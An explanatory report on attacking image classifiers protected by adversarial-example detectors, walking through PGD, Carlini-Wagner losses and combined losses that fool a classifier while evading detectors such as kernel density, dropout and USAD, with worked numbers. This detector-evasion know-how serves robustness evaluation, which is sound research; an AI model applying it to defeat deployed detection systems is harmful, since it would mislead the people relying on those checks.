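# Attacks by an adversary who knows both a classifier and its detector: the trade-off between fooling one and evading the other

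## The classifier, the detector and what the attacker knows

An image classifier takes the pixel values of an image and returns a label, such as "frog" or "airplane". An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly to make the classifier mislabel it. The change is often too small for a person to see. Researchers first tried to build classifiers that would label such inputs correctly. Those attempts kept failing, and many researchers turned to detection instead (Carlini and Wagner, 2017, *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*). They added a detector, which is a second model or statistical test that flags adversarial inputs so that the system can reject them.

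An attacker has to fool the classifier and evade the detector with the same altered image. If they know both models and their training data, they can optimise against both at once. Experiments with such attacks often show a trade-off, in which those that evade the detector are less likely to fool the classifier. Some researchers take this as evidence that combining the two models makes attacks harder, while others see it as a sign that the attack was poorly designed.

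### Small changes and how attackers find them

A neural network classifier computes one number per class, called a logit. Z(x)ᵢ denotes the logit of class i on image x. The softmax function turns the logits into positive numbers that sum to 1, which serve as probabilities. The classifier labels the image with the class that has the highest probability.

Two distances can measure how "slightly" an image has been changed. The L2 distance between two images is the ordinary Euclidean distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each pixel. The L∞ (L-infinity) distance is the largest change to any pixel value. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, turning one pixel of a greyscale image from black to white gives a distance of 1 by both measures. Brightening every pixel of a 28×28 image by 0.01 gives an L∞ distance of 0.01 but an L2 distance of 0.28.

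The perturbation budget, ε, is the largest change the attacker may make under the chosen distance. Which budgets count as small depends on the images. *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent* (Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues, 2021) uses an L∞ budget of 8/255, or eight brightness steps out of 255, on CIFAR-10, a set of 32×32 colour photographs in ten classes. *Are Generative Classifiers More Robust to Adversarial Attacks?* (Li, Bradshaw and Sharma, 2019) tests budgets from 0.1 to 0.5 on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and the digits are visibly damaged at 0.3 and above.

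The usual way to spend a fixed budget is projected gradient descent (PGD). Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write one step as

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇L(xₜ, y)) )

L is the classifier's loss, which grows as the classifier's output moves away from the true label y. The gradient ∇L gives the direction to change each pixel to raise the loss, and α is the step size. Π then puts the image back inside the budget, which for L∞ means clipping every pixel to within ε of its original value. In a targeted attack, the attacker wants one particular wrong label, t, and takes steps that lower L(x, t) instead.

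Gradient methods can get stuck, so attackers commonly restart PGD from several random points. Mądry and colleagues restarted it 100,000 times around individual test images and found that the final loss was about the same every time. They conjectured that no other gradient-based attack would do significantly better. Their evidence is for a classifier alone, where the attacker maximizes a single loss, and does not necessarily apply to a classifier with a detector.

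Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, started from the other end. Instead of fixing the budget, their attack looks for the smallest change that produces the label t. In its L2 form it minimises

‖x′ − x‖₂² + c · ℓ(x′), with ℓ(x′) = max( max{Z(x′)ᵢ : i ≠ t} − Z(x′)ₜ , −κ )

The loss ℓ uses the gap between the highest score among the other classes and the target class's score. Once the target leads by κ, a bigger lead no longer lowers the loss, so κ sets how confident the classifier will be in the wrong label. The constant c sets how much weight the attack gives to getting the wrong label relative to keeping the change small. If c is too small, the label never changes, and if it is too large, the image changes more than necessary, so the attack uses binary search to look for a good value.

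Using logits here matters. For one loss computed from the probabilities instead, Carlini and Wagner measured an average gradient of about one millionth near the original image and about one half at the nearest adversarial example, so no single value of c can suit both. An attacker who picks the wrong loss can therefore fail against a network that has no real defence.

### Adding a detector

A detector computes a detection score for each input, and the system flags the input if the score passes a threshold. If the detector flags the image, the system throws the classifier's label away; otherwise it returns the label as usual. (Some detectors treat low scores as the suspicious ones. Flipping the sign makes them the same thing.)

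Designers get the score in different ways. Some train a second network on a mixture of clean and adversarial images, or on the classifier's hidden-layer activations for those images. Others train no additional network. Li and colleagues, for example, used generative classifiers, which model how the images of each class are distributed and pick the class under which the image is most probable. The same model also provides the detection score, and the system rejects an image if it is very improbable, or improbable together with the label it received.

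The defender needs only clean data to set the threshold. They run the detector on the clean training images and pick the score that a chosen share of them exceeds. That share is the false positive rate, the fraction of clean images the system rejects. Li and colleagues chose 5% and wrote the threshold as the average training score plus a multiple of the standard deviation. The rate may be higher on new images, since the model was fitted to the training ones.

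A detection rate means little without its false positive rate, because a detector can catch more attacks simply by flagging more inputs. In 2017, Carlini and Wagner found that two detectors trained on adversarial examples caught 70% of attacks on CIFAR-10 only at a false positive rate of 40%, which is too high for practical use. They suggest reporting the detection rate at 1% false positives. Bryniarski and colleagues report their results at 5%, as many earlier papers did, and also at 50%, which they call an extreme upper bound because it would halve the protected model's accuracy.

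### Three levels of knowledge

How well a detector does also depends on what the attacker knows about it. In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2013) describe two cases for a classifier with no separate detector. Their main example is malicious PDF files. With perfect knowledge, the attacker has the trained model. With limited knowledge, the attacker knows the type of classifier and the features it uses, but has neither the trained model nor its training data, so they collect similar data, train a stand-in classifier and attack that.

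Carlini and Wagner applied the scheme to detectors and added a third attacker, who knows less than the other two. This zero-knowledge attacker does not know that a detector exists and attacks only the classifier. The limited-knowledge attacker knows what kind of detector is in place and how the defender trained it, but lacks the trained detector and the exact training data. If the classifier and detector are separate models, this attacker still has full access to the classifier. The perfect-knowledge attacker also knows the detector's parameters and can use them to attack both models together.

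The training data belongs on that list because some detectors compute their scores directly from it. One design that Carlini and Wagner studied uses the values in the classifier's last hidden layer to compare a new image with the training images that have the same label. Without those images, or similar ones, the attacker cannot compute the score.

The attacker's level of knowledge makes a large difference to the results. A defence by Kathrin Grosse and colleagues, one of the ten in the 2017 study, retrains the classifier with an extra class for adversarial examples. On MNIST it detected 98.5% of zero-knowledge attacks. A perfect-knowledge attack succeeded every time, and the defence raised the average L2 change it needed only from 2.05 to 2.26. For the limited-knowledge attack, Carlini and Wagner trained their own copy of the model on half of the data and attacked the copy, and 98% of the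 resulting adversarial examples also worked on the defender's model. These examples needed larger changes, 5.3 on average, but the average was already 5.1 against an undefended model.

The term "white-box" often refers to the classifier alone. In their main experiments, Li and colleagues use it for an attacker who can compute gradients through the classifier but is unaware of the detector. That attacker has zero knowledge in the sense used here. They test an attacker who knows everything only in an appendix. The survey *Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models* (Aldahdooh, Hamidouche and colleagues, 2021) avoids this ambiguity by listing knowledge of the classifier and knowledge of the detector separately.

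Perfect knowledge is the worst case for the defender. *Yes, Machine Learning Can Be More Secure!* (2017), a study of Android malware detection, acknowledges that attackers will seldom have it but assumes it anyway, because it puts an upper bound on the damage. Researchers disagree about whether it is the right assumption for a detector. In any case, the bound is only as good as the attack used to estimate it. As Carlini and Wagner pointed out in 2016, if a weak attack often fails, that is little evidence that a model is robust.

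### Four outcomes and one success

After an attack the label is right or wrong, and the detector has flagged the input or has not.

| | Not flagged | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| **Right label** | The attack fails outright. | The system rejects an image that the classifier labels correctly. |
| **Wrong label** | Full success: the system returns a wrong label. | The attack fools the classifier, but the system rejects the input. |

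An attack fully succeeds only if the classifier mislabels the image and the detector does not flag it. An attacker might cause some nuisance by making the system reject good images, but that is a different goal.

Two rates describe the table. Accuracy under attack is the share of attacked inputs that the classifier still labels correctly. The detection rate, as this literature mostly uses it and as Li and colleagues define it, is the share of successful misclassifications that the detector flags. It ignores the top row altogether. Together they give the joint success rate:

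joint success rate = (1 − accuracy under attack) × (1 − detection rate)

If accuracy under attack is 40%, the classifier gets 60 of every 100 attacked images wrong. If the detector flags 45 of those 60, the detection rate is 75% and the other 15 images fool both models, which matches the formula's result of 0.60 × 0.25 = 0.15. The formula does not assume that the two models fail independently, because the detection rate counts only images that the classifier got wrong.

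Computing joint success requires the right denominator. Some results give detected attacks as a share of all inputs, so the attacker's success rate is found by subtraction (1 − 0.40 − 0.45 in the example). Li and colleagues use both denominators for the same experiment, one in a chart and the other in a table, so anyone computing joint success from their paper has to check which one each uses.

Bryniarski and colleagues report a joint rate, the share of targeted attacks that succeed at a given false positive rate. They explain that a score of 94% could mean that 94% of inputs reach the target label and the detector flags none, or that all of them reach it and the detector flags 6%. This measure is stricter than the formula above because a wrong label counts only if it is the one the attacker chose. But experimenters slightly inflate the attacker's success rate if they include images that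 the classifier gets wrong even without an attack.

### Which way the trade-off runs

"Accuracy" here can mean the classifier's accuracy on clean images, its accuracy under attack, or the detector's accuracy. The claim in this debate concerns the classifier's accuracy under attack, where higher values are better for the defender. When the attacker lowers the detection score, the attack tends to fool the classifier less often, so this accuracy rises. "Detection fell but accuracy increased" therefore means that the attacker got better at evading the detector but worse at fooling the classifier.

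The perfect-knowledge experiment by Li and colleagues shows this trade-off. They attacked one of their generative classifiers on MNIST using PGD with an L∞ budget of 0.2. When the attack ignored the detector, the classifier's accuracy under attack was 35.5% and the detection rate was 90.7%. When they gave evasion substantial weight in the attack's loss, the detection rate fell to 22.4%, but accuracy rose to 71.2%.

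By the formula, joint success rose from 6.0% to 22.3% even though the classifier's accuracy doubled. The attacker fooled the classifier less often but evaded the detector more often, and did far better overall. A real trade-off between the two rates can therefore still leave the defender worse off.

The effect of having to evade the detector shows up in accuracy partly because the attack's budget is fixed. A Carlini-Wagner-style attack has no fixed budget and searches for the smallest change that meets its conditions, so an effective detector mostly forces it to change the image more. The 2017 study measures most of its defences by the size of this change, which is why the results for Grosse's scheme above are given as distances. Accuracies and distances are not directly comparable, because an attack that needs 10% more distortion might succeed every time under a generous budget but fail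 often under a tight one.

Biggio and colleagues noticed a similar trade-off in 2013, before detectors of this kind were common. They added a term to their attack that pulled the altered sample towards known legitimate ones. The sample then crossed the classifier's boundary less directly and could need more modification to get equally far. But without the extra term, the search sometimes stalled in a region with hardly any data and never crossed the boundary, so a second goal can also help an attack achieve its first.

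## How the attacker combines the two goals in one loss

PGD and the Carlini-Wagner attack each optimise a single function. An attacker who wants to fool a classifier and evade a detector therefore has to express both goals as one function, called a combined loss. The simplest version is a weighted sum:

combined loss = ℓ(x′) + λ · s(x′)

Here ℓ is a classifier loss that falls as the target label's score rises relative to the other labels' scores, and s is the detection score. The detector weight, λ, sets how much evading the detector counts relative to fooling the classifier. Li and colleagues used a loss of this kind in the MNIST experiment described above.

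*Learning to Verify* (2026), which proposes a new detector, warns that detectors can seem effective against attacks that ignore them and then fail once the attacker adds their score to the loss. But Carlini and Wagner found in 2017 that the most obvious combined loss often made a defence look much more robust than it was. They considered choosing the loss the hardest part of the attack and wrote different losses for different kinds of detector.

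### Adding an "adversarial" class

Zhitao Gong and colleagues had trained a separate network to tell clean images from adversarial ones. Its output on an image, Z_D(x), is a single logit. If it is positive, the detector flags the image, and if it is negative, the image passes. The classifier has N classes and produces the logits Z_F(x). Carlini and Wagner merged the two networks into a function G with N + 1 classes:

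G(x)ᵢ = Z_F(x)ᵢ for i ≤ N

G(x)ₙ₊₁ = (Z_D(x) + 1) · maxⱼ Z_F(x)ⱼ

The ordinary classes keep their logits. The extra class's logit is the classifier's highest logit multiplied by a factor that is above 1 if the detector flags the image and below 1 otherwise. The extra class therefore has the highest score exactly when the detector flags the image.

Suppose there are three ordinary classes, and an attacker has altered a photograph of a frog to make it look like an airplane to the classifier. The logits are now 5 for frog, 7 for airplane and 1 for truck. The attacker uses the Carlini-Wagner loss on G, which is the highest score among the other classes minus the target's score, with a floor at −κ. With κ = 0, these made-up numbers give:

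| Detector output Z_D | Frog | Airplane | Truck | "Adversarial" | Highest class | Loss for target "airplane" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +0.5 | 5 | 7 | 1 | 1.5 × 7 = 10.5 | Adversarial | 10.5 − 7 = 3.5 |
| −0.5 | 5 | 7 | 1 | 0.5 × 7 = 3.5 | Airplane | 5 − 7 = −2, raised to 0 |

The classifier mislabels the image in both rows. But when the detector output is positive, the loss is still 3.5, so the attack keeps changing the image. The loss reaches zero only when "airplane" scores higher than both the other ordinary classes and the extra class. A successful ordinary targeted attack on G therefore fools the classifier and evades the detector, and the attacker does not have to change the attack's code.

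This construction has no λ to tune, because the logits determine the balance between the two goals. While "airplane" has the largest logit among the ordinary classes and the detector flags the image, the loss equals Z_D times the airplane logit, which here is 0.5 × 7 = 3.5. Its gradient is 7 times the gradient of the detector's output plus 0.5 times the gradient of the airplane logit. The attack therefore mostly lowers the detector's output, but it also lowers the airplane logit a little. If "frog" regains the largest logit, the loss becomes (Z_D + 1) times the frog logit, minus the airplane logit, and the attack starts raising the airplane logit again.

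G behaves this way only if the classifier's highest logit is positive. If the highest logit were −2 and the detector's output +0.5, the extra class would score −3, below the classifier's top class, even though the detector flags the image. The attacker can fix this by adding the same large constant to every logit, which leaves the classifier's probabilities unchanged.

Gong's detector had caught 98% of the MNIST attacks that were not designed to evade it. The attack on G succeeded every time and changed the images by an average L2 distance of 2.31, compared to 2.05 with no detector. The attacker did not need G against the scheme by Grosse and colleagues, because the network in that scheme already has an adversarial class. The ordinary attack was enough, at the distance of 2.26 given earlier. On CIFAR-10, the distance rose by less than 5% for these two defences.

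Carlini and Wagner also used G against a detector by Jan Hendrik Metzen and colleagues, who had weighted the two goals explicitly in their own attack. This detector reads the classifier's hidden layers instead of the image. On CIFAR-10, the average distance rose 34%, from 0.169 to 0.227, but the changes were still too small to see. The detector had caught 99% of simpler attacks, but the best version Carlini and Wagner could train caught only 81% of zero-knowledge Carlini-Wagner attacks, with a false positive rate of 28%.

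### Why logits work better than probabilities

Carlini and Wagner designed G to be mostly linear in the logits to avoid the earlier problem of no single value of c suiting the whole attack. The attack leaves the original image only if c times the loss falls faster than the distance penalty rises, so the best c is roughly the inverse of the loss's slope.

Probabilities work badly in the loss because the rate at which they change with the logits varies so much. In a classifier with two classes, if the target's logit is 14 below the other one, the target's probability is about 0.0000008, and raising the logit slightly increases the probability at a rate of about 0.0000008 per unit. When the two logits are equal, the rate is 0.25, about 300,000 times higher. A value of c that is large enough to get the attack started is therefore far too large near the boundary, where the attack almost ignores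 the distance and changes the image more than it needs to. The difference between the logits avoids this problem because it changes by exactly 1 for each unit increase in the target's logit.

The same applies to the detector. Its probability output is almost flat near 1, so an attack on that probability would get the weakest gradient on the images that the detector most confidently flags as adversarial. Using the logit Z_D avoids this.

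### Penalising low density

Some detectors have no logit to use. Reuben Feinman and colleagues proposed two such detectors in *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts* (2017). One of them, kernel density estimation (KDE), is the design mentioned earlier that compares an image with the training images that share its label. With h(x) as the output of the classifier's last hidden layer, the score is

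KDE(x) = (1/|X_t|) · Σ exp( −‖h(x) − h(s)‖² / σ² ), summed over the images s in X_t

X_t is the set of training images with label t, where t is the label the classifier gives x. The parameter σ sets how quickly a training image's contribution shrinks with distance. (Carlini and Wagner's printed formula omits the minus sign. Without it, the density would grow with distance.) The detector flags x if the density is too low.

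To get past it, Carlini and Wagner added a second term to their loss:

minimise ‖x − x′‖₂² + c · ( ℓ(x′) + ℓ₂(x′) ), with ℓ₂(x′) = max( −log KDE(x′) − m, 0 )

The constant m is the median of −log KDE over the training images. Carlini and Wagner call it ε, but this report uses ε for the perturbation budget. The penalty is zero once the altered image has a higher density than half of the training images.

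Suppose the target class has only three training images, and their squared distances from the altered image, divided by σ², are 1, 2 and 3. The density is then the average of 0.37, 0.14 and 0.05, or about 0.18, and −log KDE is 1.69. If m is 1.2, the penalty is 0.49. Halving all three squared distances raises the density to 0.40 and lowers −log KDE to 0.92, which is below m, so the penalty disappears.

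The logarithm plays the same role that logits play for a classifier. Far from the training images, the density is close to zero and almost flat. At a scaled squared distance of 20 from a single training image, for example, the density is about 0.000000002, but −log KDE is 20 and falls steadily as the image gets closer.

Both ℓ and ℓ₂ also stop falling once the attacker has met the condition. In a plain weighted sum, an attack could keep lowering the detection score after the detector had stopped flagging the image, and that could outweigh a failure to fool the classifier. Here, exceeding one goal can't make up for missing the other, at least when κ = 0. The attack can still trade progress on one goal for progress on the other while neither is met.

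Carlini and Wagner ran this attack in two phases. They first ignored the detector and searched for an image with the target label. The detector usually flagged the result, so they used it as the starting point for a second search that included the density penalty. Splitting the search let them use a different c in each phase. It probably also helps because the detector compares an image with the training images that share its current label, so the density refers to the wrong class until the label changes.

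The attack evaded the detector on MNIST, but the average distance rose from 2.05 to 3.81, where people begin to notice the changes. This increase may overstate how much protection the detector gave. A defender who accepts a false positive rate of 5% flags only the least dense images, while the attack aimed for the median density, a much stricter goal. On CIFAR-10, the adversarial example closest to an image already had a higher density than the image itself in 80% of cases, so Carlini and Wagner did not need a combined loss.

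### Averaging over dropout networks

Feinman's other detector relies on dropout, which switches off randomly chosen neurons in the classifier. The defender runs the image through the network many times (30 in Carlini and Wagner's tests), with different neurons switched off each time. The score U(x) is the sum of the variances of the class probabilities across these runs, and the detector flags the image if the score exceeds a threshold τ. With τ = 0.02, the detector caught 75% of zero-knowledge attacks on MNIST. On CIFAR-10 it caught 95%.

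Carlini and Wagner first tried to reuse the extra class, giving it the score (1 + U(x) − τ) · max Z(x). As with Gong's detector, this score exceeds every other score exactly when the detector flags the image. But the detector still caught 60% of the adversarial examples. They traced the failure to U, which depends on probabilities instead of logits, so no value of c worked well.

They then dropped U from the loss entirely. They sampled K versions of the network, each with a fixed set of neurons switched off, and added up the ordinary logit losses:

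ℓ′(x′) = ℓ_Z₁(x′) + ℓ_Z₂(x′) + … + ℓ_Z_K(x′)

If all of the sampled networks predict the target label and K is large enough, the defender's network will probably predict it too, whichever neurons the defender switches off. The runs should then agree, which keeps U low.

Runs that agree on the label can still push U over the threshold. If a two-class network gives the target a probability of 0.6 in one run and 0.9 in another, both runs produce the target label, but U is 0.045, more than twice the threshold. The target's margin over the other classes has to be similar, and preferably large, in every run. An attacker can arrange this by raising κ.

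With the new loss, the attack succeeded 98% of the time against the same detector. If Carlini and Wagner had stopped after their first attempt, they could have reported that the defence catches 60% of attacks by someone with perfect knowledge of it. The second attack assumed the same knowledge and did better because its loss was easier to optimise.

Dropout still forced the attacker to change the images more. The average distance between original and altered images rose to 3.68 on MNIST and about fivefold, to 1.1, on CIFAR-10, where the changes remained invisible. Carlini and Wagner called dropout the only defence in their study that they had not completely broken. The attacker cannot know which neurons the defender will switch off, so the altered image has to work on networks the attacker has never seen, which is nearly as hard as attacking a model without access to its parameters.

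### What evasion cost in 2017

The table gives the average L2 distances for the attacks above, all by attackers with perfect knowledge.

| Defence | Dataset | Without defence | With defence | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grosse's extra class | MNIST | 2.05 | 2.26 | 10% |
| Gong's detector network | MNIST | 2.05 | 2.31 | 13% |
| Kernel density | MNIST | 2.05 | 3.81 | 86% |
| Dropout | MNIST | 2.05 | 3.68 | 80% |
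| Metzen's hidden-layer detector | CIFAR-10 | 0.169 | 0.227 | 34% |

These numbers show how well the first detectors withstood attack and are not a guide to current ones. Carlini and Wagner chose the first seven papers that proposed detectors, and had to rebuild seven of the ten defences themselves because the code was not available. The networks were small by today's standards.

The results for kernel density and dropout also come from attacking each detector separately. *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts* recommends using the two together because they handle complementary situations. An attacker could add the density penalty to the averaged dropout loss, but evading both detectors might require a larger change to the input than evading either one, and the separate results do not show how much larger.

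Sometimes the attacker can evade the detector by limiting which changes the attack may make, so the loss needs no detector term to weigh against fooling the classifier. A detector by Dan Hendrycks and Kevin Gimpel uses principal component analysis, which rewrites images as combinations of fixed patterns, ordered by how much the training images vary along them. On MNIST, adversarial examples stand out in the last of these patterns. Carlini and Wagner found that this was because pixels near the border are almost always black in clean digits, while attacks tend to brighten them slightly. When they let the attack change images only along the earlier patterns, the detector did not catch the results.

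### What the training samples add

If the detector is an ordinary neural network, like Gong's, an attacker who has its weights can compute its score and gradient without the training images. For a kernel density detector, the attacker has to include the training images, or similar ones, in the loss itself.

The samples help the attacker set a goal. The constant m is a median over the training set, and defenders often use clean training images to set their thresholds too. An attacker who has these images can run the detector on them and work out how far the score has to move. Without them, the attacker has to guess. The detector will flag the image if the guess is too low, while too high a guess means changing the image more than necessary.

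The samples also determine the direction of each step. Differentiating −log KDE with respect to the hidden-layer output h(x′) gives

(2/σ²) · Σ wₛ · ( h(x′) − h(s) )

where wₛ is training image s's share of the total density. A step that lowers the penalty therefore moves h(x′) towards a weighted average of the training images of the target class, and the nearest ones count most. In the example with scaled squared distances of 1, 2 and 3, the weights are 67%, 24% and 9%. The attacker then uses backpropagation, the standard way of computing gradients through a network, to turn this direction into changes to the pixels.

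Summing over the whole training set at every step is slow, so Carlini and Wagner used only 100 randomly chosen training images in the optimisation, fewer than 5% of the total. The attack still evaded the detector, so a small representative sample is about as useful as the full training set for attacking this detector.

Nearest-neighbour methods are harder to attack with gradients. A k-nearest-neighbour classifier finds the k training samples closest to an input and gives it their most common label. A small change to the input usually leaves the vote unchanged, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. In *On the Robustness of Deep K-Nearest Neighbors*, Sitawarin and Wagner (2019) replaced the vote with a smoother objective. Their attack picks the group of training samples from one wrong class with the lowest average distance to the input, called "guide samples", and uses gradient descent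 to bring the input within a set distance of each.

Their attack was moderately stronger than simpler ones against plain nearest-neighbour classifiers. It did much better than other attacks against Deep k-Nearest Neighbors, a defence that compares the hidden layers of a neural network instead of the raw inputs. *Minimum-Norm Adversarial Examples on KNN and KNN-Based Models* (2020) describes a version that updates the guide samples and the distance threshold during the attack. This version uses nearby training samples of other classes both as targets and as points from which to restart the search.

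Both papers are about classifiers, but the method should carry over to detectors that use distances to training samples. Carlini and Wagner described the kernel density detector as effectively a nearest-neighbour classifier on a neural network's features.

For newer detectors, how the defender divided the training samples may also matter. *Learning to Verify* splits the training set into four parts (20%, 50%, 15% and 15%) and trains the classifier on only two of them. An attacker who had all the images but did not know the split could build a similar detector, but probably not an identical one.

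### Clean data in the loss: a detector from 2026

In *USAD* (Uncertainty-aware Statistical Adversarial Detection), Zhou, Tian and colleagues (2026) describe an attack whose loss explicitly includes clean data. The detector compares a batch of incoming images with a reference set of clean ones and flags the whole batch if the two differ too much.

USAD compares two sets of images by combining two measures into one statistic. Both measures use the features that the classifier computes in its second-to-last layer. Variance discrepancy (VD) is the squared difference between how widely the features spread in the two sets. To compute perturbation-based covariance discrepancy (PCD), USAD adds random noise to each image 200 times, records how the features vary in response, and compares these patterns across the two sets.

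The threshold comes from a permutation test. The defender pools the two sets, reshuffles them into new groups 100 times and recomputes the statistic each time. If the original value is higher than about 95% of the reshuffled ones, the detector flags the batch, which keeps the false positive rate at 5% or below. The pool includes the attacker's images, so the attacker can't look up a fixed threshold in advance.

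Zhou and colleagues tested the detector with an attack that knows both models:

maximise Σᵢ L( f(xᵢ + ζᵢ), cᵢ ) − STAT( D, {xᵢ + ζᵢ} ), with ‖ζᵢ‖∞ ≤ ε for every i

L is the classifier's loss on an image xᵢ with true label cᵢ, and ζᵢ is the change to that image. STAT is the statistic the attacker wants to keep low, which can be VD, PCD or the combination. D is the set of clean images the attacker alters, and it replaces the defender's reference set. Since the statistic describes a whole set of images, the attack optimises all the changes together.

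The formula has no weight λ to balance its two parts, which can differ greatly in size. The classifier loss is a sum that grows with the number of images, while VD is always between 0 and 1. The combined USAD statistic can be much larger, because it scales VD and PCD by how much they vary on clean data. The balance between the two parts therefore depends on which statistic the attacker uses. The formula also has no cut-off like the one in the density penalty, so the attack can keep lowering the statistic after evading the detector.

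The main test used CIFAR-10, an L∞ budget of 4/255 and five attack steps. The table shows the share of adversarial batches that each statistic detected.

| Statistic | Images per batch | PGD on the classifier alone | Combined loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| VD | 10 | 100% | 18.6% |
| VD | 50 | 100% | 61.4% |
| PCD | 10 | 48.6% | 38.8% |
| PCD | 50 | 100% | 91.4% |
| USAD | 10 | 100% | 81.8% |
| USAD | 50 | 100% | 100% |

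VD alone caught every batch when the attack ignored it, but fewer than one in five batches of ten images when the attack took it into account. USAD performed much better. These rates cover only images that fooled the classifier, so they do not measure how often the attack fooled the classifier, or how often it both fooled the classifier and evaded detection.

But five steps is a short attack. In a separate test on CIFAR-10, Zhou and colleagues used a 200-step Carlini-Wagner-style attack that minimised the L2 distance together with a classifier loss and a detector loss. With 50 images per batch, USAD detected 44.8% of the batches and PCD 41.5%. USAD had detected every batch of this size in the five-step test, though the two tests are not directly comparable because the longer attack has no fixed L∞ budget. The longer attack also used fixed weights, 0.01 for the classifier loss and 1.0 for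 the detector loss, so an attacker who searched for better weights might lower the detection rate further.

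## The case that a classifier and a detector protect each other

Most of the detectors above are tests added to a finished classifier, and they play no part in choosing the label. Li and colleagues use one model both to choose the label and to detect attacks. They argue that if such a model mislabels an image, it should nearly always flag the image as suspicious too. When they attacked the classifier and the detector together, the detection rate fell but the classifier's accuracy rose. They took this as a sign that the attacker "cannot break both the classifier and detector working in tandem".

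### A classifier that models the images

Most neural network classifiers are discriminative. They learn how probable each label is for a given image, and they return a label even for an image unlike anything in the training data. A generative classifier learns the joint probability p(x, y), which is the probability of seeing image x together with label y. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each label:

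p(y | x) = p(x, y) / Σ p(x, y′), summed over all labels y′

This is a softmax over the values log p(x, y), so those values are the classifier's logits. Here, a low logit for "cat" means that the image would be a very unusual picture of a cat, whereas a logit in an ordinary network has no clear meaning by itself.

Naive Bayes, the best-known generative classifier, treats pixels as independent within a class, which describes images poorly. The deep Bayes classifier uses a neural network to generate the whole image from a latent code z, a list of 64 numbers in the MNIST version. Li and colleagues tried several designs and ran the combined attack on two generative ones, GBZ and GBY. In GBZ, the code determines both the label and the image. In GBY, the label determines which codes are likely, and the code determines the image.

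The classifier estimates p(x, y) by drawing ten likely codes for each label and taking a weighted average, because computing it exactly would mean averaging over every possible code. The draws are random, so the same image gets slightly different logits each time.

### Why a wrong label should look suspicious

The same model supports three detectors:

- Marginal detection flags an image if −log p(x) is above a threshold. The probability p(x) adds up p(x, y) over all labels, so this test catches images that are improbable whatever their label.
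- Logit detection flags an image if −log p(x, F(x)) is above a threshold, where F(x) is the label that the classifier gives it. Each label has its own threshold.
- KL detection compares the image's label probabilities with the average probabilities for training images of the same label. It measures the difference with the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence and flags the image if the difference is unusually large. This mostly catches predictions that are less certain than normal.

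Suppose a model knows only the digits 4 and 9, and logit detection flags an image if −log p(x, F(x)) is above 110. A clean 4 has a logit of −100 for "4" and −120 for "9". An attacker who wants the label "9" could end up with any of these images (the numbers are made up):

| Attacked image | Logit for "4" | Logit for "9" | Probability of "9" | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Improbable | −125 | −120 | 99.3% | Logit detection flags it, since 120 is above 110. |
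| Ambiguous | −105.5 | −105 | 62% | It passes logit detection, but KL detection flags it. |
| Convincing 9 | −125 | −105 | Almost 100% | It passes both. |

Only the convincing 9 is useful to the attacker. But if the model is accurate, an image that it scores as a plausible 9 and an implausible 4 really does look like a 9. The attacker has then changed the digit into a 9, so the label "9" is correct.

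Using one model for both classification and detection matters to this argument. A separately trained generative model used as a detector may rely on different features from the classifier, so an image could stay close enough to real data to pass the detector and still fool the classifier. In deep Bayes, the highest logit determines the label, and logit detection tests that same logit.

The link between the classifier and the detector can also help the attacker. Raising the logit for "9" both makes the wrong label more likely and lowers the detection score. But a small change to the image may not raise that logit enough. Lowering the logit for "4" instead fools the classifier but leaves an image that is improbable under both labels.

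This protection depends on how accurate the model is. If it gives a high probability to images that no person would call a 9, the attacker can use those. Li and colleagues acknowledge earlier findings that generative models miss some outliers. They suggest also flagging images that are too probable, but do not test the idea.

### Evidence from attacks that ignore the detector

In the main experiments, the attacker did not know about the detectors. The table shows PGD attacks on GBZ for MNIST, with thresholds set to flag 5% of clean training images. The joint success rates here and below were calculated from the published accuracy and detection rates using the earlier formula.

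| L∞ budget | Accuracy under attack | Logit detection rate | Joint success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 85.1% | 52.2% | 7.1% |
| 0.2 | 57.4% | 66.3% | 14.4% |
| 0.3 | 32.5% | 91.5% | 5.7% |
| 0.4 | 19.3% | 99.8% | 0.2% |
| 0.5 | 11.6% | 100.0% | 0.0% |

With a larger budget, the attack fooled the classifier more often, but its images were much easier to detect. At a budget of 0.5, the classifier got almost nine in ten images wrong and the detector caught all of them, which is the improbable case from the example.

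The Carlini-Wagner attack, which looks for small changes, gave an ambiguous result. Against GFZ, another generative design, it reduced accuracy to 28.6% at one setting. Marginal detection caught only 11.7% of the successful attacks and logit detection 25.3%, but KL detection caught 95.3%. Many of the altered digits were hard to read (some 4s looked like something between a 4 and a 9), so it is debatable whether the classifier was wrong about them.

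Li and colleagues also checked for gradient masking, where an attack fails because the model's gradients are uninformative, even though adversarial examples exist nearby. If that were the problem, an attack that does not use the model's gradients should do better than PGD. They tried one such attack, SPSA, which estimates gradients from changes in the logits. At a budget of 0.3 on MNIST, SPSA left GBZ with 79.0% accuracy, while PGD left it with 29.7%. Attacks built on copies of the classifier were also weaker than PGD.

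These checks covered only the classifier, and passing them did not mean that PGD was close to the best possible attack. When the attacker also took the random codes into account, GBZ's accuracy at a budget of 0.2 fell from 57.4% to 35.5%.

### The loss for attacking both

For the combined attack, Li and colleagues assumed perfect knowledge, including that the classifier draws its codes at random. The attacker uses PGD to find a change η, within the budget, that minimises

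Σₖ log pₖ(y | x + η) + λ · max( 0, Φ(x + η, y) − δ )

In the first term, y is the true label and pₖ is the classifier's output using only the k-th draw of latent codes. The attacker lowers this term to make the true label less probable, and accepts any wrong label. Summing over the draws makes the attack more likely to work whichever codes the defender draws. Carlini and Wagner averaged over dropout networks for the same reason.

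In the second term, Φ is the detection score and δ is its threshold. The penalty is zero if the detector does not flag the image. Otherwise, the penalty grows with the distance between Φ and δ, multiplied by λ.

For the improbable image in the example, the classifier gives the true label "4" a probability of 0.7%, which has a logarithm of about −5, so the first term is about −50 over ten draws. The detection score is 10 above the threshold, so the penalty is 1 if λ is 0.1, 10 if λ is 1 and 100 if λ is 10. Removing the penalty gains the attack little when λ is 0.1, but when λ is 10 the attack does better without the penalty even if the classifier then returns to the right label.

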